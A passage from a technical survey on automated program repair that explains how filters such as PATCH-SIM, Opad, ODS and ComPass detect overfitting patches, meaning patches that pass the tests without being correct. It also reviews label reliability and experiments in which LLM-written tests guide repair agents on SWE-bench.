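The participants rated the overfitting suggestions lower in quality than the correct ones, but most still submitted an overfitting patch. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers were better at recognising overfitting patches. Some participants also submitted overfitting patches, 11 in total, in tasks where they had not seen an overfitting suggestion.

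These were students working on unfamiliar code, and the researchers had chosen bugs that a person could fix within 30 minutes. METR's maintainers knew their projects and rejected many patches that passed the tests, so they were probably harder to mislead. But Meta's engineers sometimes received patches for code they did not know, and six of the 100 comments were about how hard it was to find a suitable reviewer.

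## How well overfitting patches can be filtered out

Developers often miss errors in suggested patches, so researchers have built filters that automatically check patches that pass the tests. A useful filter rejects many overfitting patches but very few correct ones, because rejecting the only correct patch for a bug leaves the bug unrepaired.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

The most direct filters search for an input on which the patched program behaves differently from the developers' repaired version. DiffTGen, an early filter for Java, generates inputs with EvoSuite and adds code to record the values computed around the change. If the two versions produce different values, an oracle, often a person, decides whether the patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues report that DiffTGen identified 39 of 79 suspect patches as overfitting.

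Ye and colleagues used a simpler method, which they call random testing with ground truth (RGT). It generates tests from the developers' repaired program and rejects any patch that fails one. They ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, 30 times each. They then ran these tests three times on the repaired program and discarded any that failed, since those were unreliable.

RGT caught 274 of the 381 patches already labelled overfitting, while DiffTGen caught 143. DiffTGen compares only values, so it can miss a patch that makes the program throw an exception or run out of memory. RGT caught only 9 of 37 on the Closure compiler, partly because the generators had difficulty building the complex inputs a compiler needs.

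RGT also flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. The tools' developers confirmed that ten of these labels were wrong. Two of the ten patches inserted the right statement, `next(pos)`, but placed it one or two lines too early, outside the `if` block where it belonged. They look almost identical to the human-written fix, but they run out of memory on some inputs.

The other six were false alarms. In one, the patch calculated a logarithm that the developers' version looked up in a table, and the two results differed in the fifteenth decimal place. In another, the generator set a tolerance to a negative number, which makes no sense for that program.

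Finding an input that exposes a difference can take many tries. *Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this search by inferring general rules, or invariants, from how each version of the program runs on the existing tests. One bug in Commons Math made an optimiser loop forever, and Kali's overfitting patch made it return after the first pass. In the patched program, an iteration counter always rises by exactly one per call, which is not true of the faulty program or the developers' version. Invariants alone caught about half of 508 overfitting patches, and adding a classifier trained on labelled patches raised the share to 79%.

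All of these filters need the reference patch, so they can audit a benchmark, as PatchDiff and SWE-ABS did, but cannot check patches for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### Comparing runs before and after the patch

Without a reference patch, a filter needs some other sign that a patch is wrong. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced PATCH-SIM, which measures how much a patch changes the program's behaviour in each test. A correct patch should change behaviour considerably in the tests that originally failed and very little in those that passed.

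PATCH-SIM represents a run as the sequence of statements that the program executes. For two runs a and b,

distance(a, b) = 1 − (length of their longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer run)

If a test executed statements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the patch and 1, 2, 5 after it, the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The filter then works as follows:

1. Randoop generates new test inputs that reach the patched method. PATCH-SIM uses up to 20 of them.
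2. Nobody knows the right outputs for these inputs, so PATCH-SIM runs them on the faulty program and finds the existing test with the most similar run. It labels the new test "passing" or "failing" to match.
3. It runs all the tests, old and new, before and after the patch and measures the distance for each.
4. It rejects the patch if the largest distance for any passing test is at least 0.25, or is at least as large as the average distance for the failing tests.

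In one JFreeChart bug, drawing a chart without data caused an exception. jKali's patch made the drawing method return immediately, and every test passed because the tests checked only for exceptions. But a test that had previously drawn a chart now skipped the drawing code. PATCH-SIM rejected the patch because it changed the execution of a passing test so much.

On 139 patches from older tools, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches (56%) and none of the 29 correct ones. The generated inputs added little, since the original tests alone were enough to reject 54 incorrect patches. The absence of wrong rejections in this sample does not rule out an occasional one, because a filter that wrongly rejected 10% of correct patches would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting none of 29.

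Xiong and colleagues also tried PATCH-SIM on 194 patches by human developers, and it rejected 16 (8%). In 10 of these, the passing tests behaved almost the same as before but executed different statements, for example because the developers had called another method that did the same job. The filter therefore penalises patches that restructure code, even when they are correct.

### Checking for crashes and memory errors

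Crashes and memory errors are wrong whatever the program is supposed to do, so Opad can use them to reject patches without knowing the right output. It generates inputs by fuzzing and rejects a patch if it introduces either kind of failure. Wu and colleagues report that it rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%) for C programs. When its developers built it into the repair tool SPR, however, SPR repaired only one more bug correctly. A crash also doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, since a valid patch may expose a separate fault that was already in the program.

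Opad is much weaker in Java, which already prevents most memory errors. Xiong and colleagues adapted it to look for new exceptions, but it rejected none of their 110 incorrect patches. With more test inputs, it rejected three. This kind of filter can't detect a patch that returns a wrong answer without raising an exception, such as one that removes a discount.

### Classifiers trained on labelled patches

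A classifier trained on example patches can predict whether a new patch is likely to be wrong without running the program. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes one called ODS. ODS compares the structure of the code before and after the patch and records 202 features, such as whether the patch uses a local variable, moves existing code, or wraps a statement in an `if`. A large set of small decision trees, fitted to labelled patches, turns these features into a probability that the patch overfits.

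In a test on 902 patches from 19 tools, ODS caught 620 of 654 overfitting patches (95%) but rejected 66 of 248 correct ones (27%). On nearly the same set, PATCH-SIM caught 249 of 641 overfitting patches (39%) and rejected 51 of 237 correct ones (22%). It had done better on the set used in its original test.

In newer classifiers, a language model derives the features. Just renaming a variable may change how such a model classifies a patch. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewriting code without changing what it does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and training the model BERT to represent the two versions similarly. It then trains BERT and a classifier together on 2,274 labelled patches and their rewritten copies.

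ComPass classified 88% of patches correctly, but its precision and recall imply that about half the patches in the test were correct. Repair tools often return a much larger proportion of overfitting patches. Suppose a tool returned 1,905 overfitting patches and 83 correct ones, and ComPass rejected 88% of the overfitting patches and accepted 88% of the correct ones. It would accept about 229 overfitting patches and 73 correct ones, so about three-quarters of the patches that a developer saw would still be overfitting.

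### The same filters on patches from another tool

Those 1,905 overfitting and 83 correct patches are PraPR's actual output, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used in *Attention* to re-evaluate existing filters. Most tools behind earlier patch sets stop at the first plausible patch, whereas PraPR tries every one-line edit in its search space and keeps every one that passes the tests. At least two people compared each patch with the developers' fix.

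The next table compares the results with those for the 902 older patches. "Anti-patterns" is a list of forbidden edits, such as deleting a control statement or adding an early exit. PATCH-SIM could process only part of the PraPR set, and the ODS figures cover only the older Defects4J bugs.

| Filter | Older patches: overfitting rejected | Older patches: correct rejected | PraPR: overfitting rejected | PraPR: correct rejected |
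|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH-SIM | 249 of 641 (39%) | 51 of 237 (22%) | 210 of 493 (43%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Opad with EvoSuite | 92 of 654 (14%) | 0 of 248 | 267 of 1,905 (14%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |
| Opad with Randoop | 67 of 654 (10%) | 0 of 248 | 346 of 1,905 (18%) | 15 of 83 (18%) |
| Anti-patterns | 219 of 654 (33%) | 37 of 248 (15%) | 361 of 1,905 (19%) | 28 of 83 (34%) |
| ODS | 620 of 654 (95%) | 66 of 248 (27%) | 1,034 of 1,263 (82%) | 32 of 46 (70%) |

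A filter that rejected patches at random would reject the same proportion of correct and overfitting ones. On the PraPR patches, Opad with Randoop did no better than random rejection, and the anti-patterns did worse. With EvoSuite, Opad rarely rejected a correct patch, but it let 86% of the overfitting ones through.

ODS's results differed the most between the older patches and PraPR's. It lowered the overfitting share from 73% to 16% on the older patches, but only from 96% to 94% on PraPR's, where it also discarded more than two-thirds of the correct patches. Yang and colleagues explain that PraPR's edits are too small to affect most of ODS's 202 features. For one JFreeChart bug, ODS accepted 11 patches that only replaced one method call with another.

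Other filters rank patches by how closely they resemble the original code, on the theory that correct fixes are small. This fails when a tiny edit has a large effect. Changing `if (this.rightBlock != null)` to `if (false)` alters a few characters but disables the whole block. On one measure of edit size, this patch scored 6, while the equivalent patch that deletes the block scored 51.

With three such rankings, a developer would read an average of 6.3 to 7.2 PraPR patches before reaching a correct one, from lists averaging 9.6 patches. All three did worse than random order, which would take an average of at most (9.6 + 1)/2 = 5.3 patches, and fewer if a list held several correct ones.

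A language model ranked the patches better. Yang and colleagues used CodeT5, a model trained on code, to calculate

score = −Σ log(probability of each token)

A token is a word or symbol, and a low score means that the model assigns the code a high probability. Putting patches with low scores first reduced the average to 4.1 patches, a modest improvement on random order.

The filters also rejected many patches written by human developers. PATCH-SIM rejected 65 of 175 (37%), far more than the 8% in its original evaluation. ODS rejected more than 40%. Opad rejected 14% or 21% of 796, depending on the test generator, which is about the same as the share of overfitting PraPR patches it rejected. These filters can reject a patch because it makes a large change to the code.

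### Correct repairs lost through filtering

Filtering out patches can reduce a developer's review work but also remove correct patches. Wu and colleagues report that a study called PRISM examined whole ranked lists of patches instead of judging each patch separately. It found that several filters reduced manual review but discarded correct patches that the repair tool had ranked first.

Williams and colleagues' study of the practical shortcomings of these filters includes 819 patches from older tools, 84% of which are overfitting. If PATCH-SIM performed on them as it did on the 902 older patches, it would remove 268 overfitting patches and 28 correct ones, and the overfitting share would fall only to 81%.

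When a tool returns only two patches per bug, the median that Petke and colleagues found, reading them all is a serious alternative to filtering. If one of the two is correct, a filter that rejects 22% of correct patches will hide it about one time in five. Filters are more useful when a tool returns dozens of patches, or when a system applies a patch without anyone reading it.

### How reliable the labels are

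Researchers measure filters against human labels, which are uncertain. In a 2019 study by Le and others, *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements per patch. Wu and colleagues report that all five agreed on 118 patches (62%). The majority verdict usually matched the label from the repair tool's developers, but the reviewers had not written the projects and could not know everything the maintainers intended.

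Even several outside reviewers can misjudge a patch. Ye and colleagues report that the reviewers in this study rejected the disputed JFreeChart patch that the DeepRepair and jGenProg developers later accepted as correct.

When an overfitting patch is mislabelled "correct", a filter that rejects it appears to have made a mistake, and a classifier trained on the label learns to accept similar patches. These errors are concentrated in the difficult cases: RGT found no problem with the 160 "correct" patches that were identical to the developers' fix, but 10 of the other 97 were wrong. Small differences between filters on these patch sets may therefore be due more to labelling errors than to the filters themselves.

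### Filters for language-model patches

Researchers developed the filters PATCH-SIM, Opad and ODS mostly on small edits by older tools. These filters reject a high proportion of developers' patches, so they may also reject many correct patches from language-model agents that rewrite several functions or files. Wu and colleagues argue that any such filter needs to be re-evaluated before it is used on agents' patches.

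Language models can filter patches by judging them or by writing tests for them. Most of the patches that Meta's model judged acceptable were not, and the strictest check by Google's model judge hid most of the successful patches. Developers can run generated tests to see why a patch failed, but these tests can also reject good patches. In one experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported issues, 47.8% of the patches that passed the generated tests were correct according to the benchmark's own tests, but the filter discarded four-fifths of the correct patches.

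A generated test may reproduce an issue and still fail to separate correct patches from wrong ones. SWEPatchTest (Wu et al., 2026) examines this with 619 tasks and 82,579 candidate patches. With the best setup, the generated tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9.21%, or 57 tasks. That standard is strict, since a single misclassified patch is enough to miss it. The labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, so some of the "correct" patches may themselves overfit.

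Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, measured the effect of an agent relying on such tests. One agent writes a test from the issue without seeing any patch, and the test must fail on the faulty program. A second agent then revises its patch up to five times. It cannot change the test, and so cannot weaken it, but both agents may still misread the issue in the same way.

The table shows how often the repair agent's patches passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, depending on who wrote the tests that guided the agent. "Qwen" refers to Qwen-3.5-35B, a fairly small open model.

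| Source of the guiding tests | Repairs by Qwen | Repairs by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen | 57.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| The developers' own tests | 69.4% | 89.7% |

Qwen's own tests made its repairs worse. Only 22% of the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's tests. Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen to write tests, which raised its share to 62%. With tests from the trained model, the untrained agent's repair rate rose to 64.1%. That rate counts plausible patches, some of which may overfit.

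On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests raised its own score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the developers' tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests covered too little. Each generated set targets one behaviour, but a typical Pro task has three developer tests for the required change, compared with one in Verified.
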